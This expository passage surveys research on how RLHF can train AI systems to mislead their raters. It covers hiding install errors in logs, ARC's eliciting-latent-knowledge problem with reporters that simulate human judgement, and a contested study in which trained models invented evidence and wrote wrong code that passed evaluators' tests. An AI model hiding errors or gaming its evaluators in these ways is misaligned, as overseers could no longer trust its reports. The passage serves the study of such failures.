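In the first setting, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the rater believes the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6. In the second setting, the rater is suspicious enough to remove this incentive, but the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which looks to the rater like an attempt to hide a failure. The result is overjustification, as RLHF selects a policy that leaves errors visible but attempts an installation that will probably fail.

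A rater who knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly would make neither mistake on average. If the assistant always tries CUDA and hides its errors, this rater would infer a hidden failure from any log with only the drivers and score it accordingly.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

A learning system could try to account for the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true reward, but not always. The ratings can't distinguish two candidates for $G$ if their averages under the rater's beliefs differ by the same constant (possibly zero) for every possible observation.

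The ratings in the CUDA example still fit more than one reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the ratings show only that success is worth 10 on average. It could be worth 10 in both cases, or 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. An assistant trained on the second reward would switch them off every time.

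In another example, the assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a Python library. The log normally records only failures, so if it shows nothing after the Python installation, either NumPy installed correctly or the assistant never tried. Ordinary RLHF with a trusting rater produces an assistant that skips NumPy, while a suspicious rater leads to one that writes a long log the user doesn't want. But here the system can distinguish the values of the two possibilities if it knows the rater's beliefs. Every step of "install Python and stop" also occurs in sequences that the rater can identify, so the system can calculate the value of stopping. The rater's value for a silent log is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by the rater's beliefs, so the system can then calculate the value of a silent success.

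The same method works for the wristbands if the system knows the supervisor's 90% and 10% and also knows that only age matters. Let $a$ be the value of serving an adult and $m$ that of serving a minor. Then

$$0.9a + 0.1m = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1a + 0.9m = -0.8$$

which gives $a = 1$ and $m = -1$. If the system wrongly assumes 95% and 5%, it gets about 0.89 and −0.89, which still favours serving adults. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, where no ambiguity remains, small errors about the rater's beliefs lead to small errors in the learned reward. But if the reward might depend on both age and bands, there are four unknown values and only two equations, and the two supervisors are again indistinguishable.

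They tried the method with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one success to luck. Real raters' beliefs are harder to obtain, since they differ from person to person and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds the loss when raters are wrong about the agent's abilities. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) fits the reward to estimates of the hidden state instead of the latest observation, much as the policy counterfactual rewards the robot according to estimated age. This can separate histories whose final observations look alike, but the benefit depends on how accurate the estimates are.

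A more direct remedy is to let raters see everything in some cases. If a few recordings showed the guest's ID, a 15-year-old with a band would look bad to the first supervisor and fine to the second.

### Two reporters that agree on every case people can check

Raters could also ask the AI about the facts they can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines why the answers might not be honest. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose forecasts look good. Some of these sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly, so the information people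 need is somewhere in its calculations.

The obvious plan is to train a *reporter*, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only in cases they understand, so training might produce either a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's information into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

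ARC proposed ways of training the reporter and, for each one, looked for a conceivable case in which it would still produce a human simulator.

| Proposal | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result | The labels include tricks that onlookers miss | A reporter that reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any onlooker |
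| AI assistants extend what people understand | People can then label more sophisticated tricks | Training a network may uncover facts far more cheaply than science can explain them |
| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | Their labels draw on a model as good as the predictor's | The best model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
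| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training cases may be quick to simulate |
| Penalise use of the predictor's last steps | The theft comes before the final picture | Once a robber has rigged the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A simulator needs only the video, so it works with most of them | A simulator could recognise its own predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
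| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people would notice | It could choose answers that look consistent to people |

A single conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal, so the table doesn't show that any of them would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues adopted this standard because they feared that methods that work on weaker systems might stop working soon after AI surpassed people. They thought that penalizing slowness and inconsistency together might still work if honesty took less computation than maintaining a consistent false story. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

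### Did training for approval mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after it is trained with RLHF. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small for 2024. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

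One version of the reading model was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
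|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on answers from before training, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which made them more accurate and made their wrong answers mislead people far less often.

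The trained reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. A small model may not internally represent that its program is wrong, so this result doesn't show that the model was concealing the error.

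*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes the main result. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the December 2025 LessWrong version of the critique, they call their own evidence "not comprehensive". They also doubt that the original results reveal much about standard RLHF, where the feedback comes from paid annotators, whose incentives may differ from those of users.

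If the critics are right, the original numbers may still describe how people respond to a model that has exploited a badly flawed reward, but they would no longer show that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate but less direct evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). These figures measure satisfaction and wording, so they don't show whether readers accepted more false answers.
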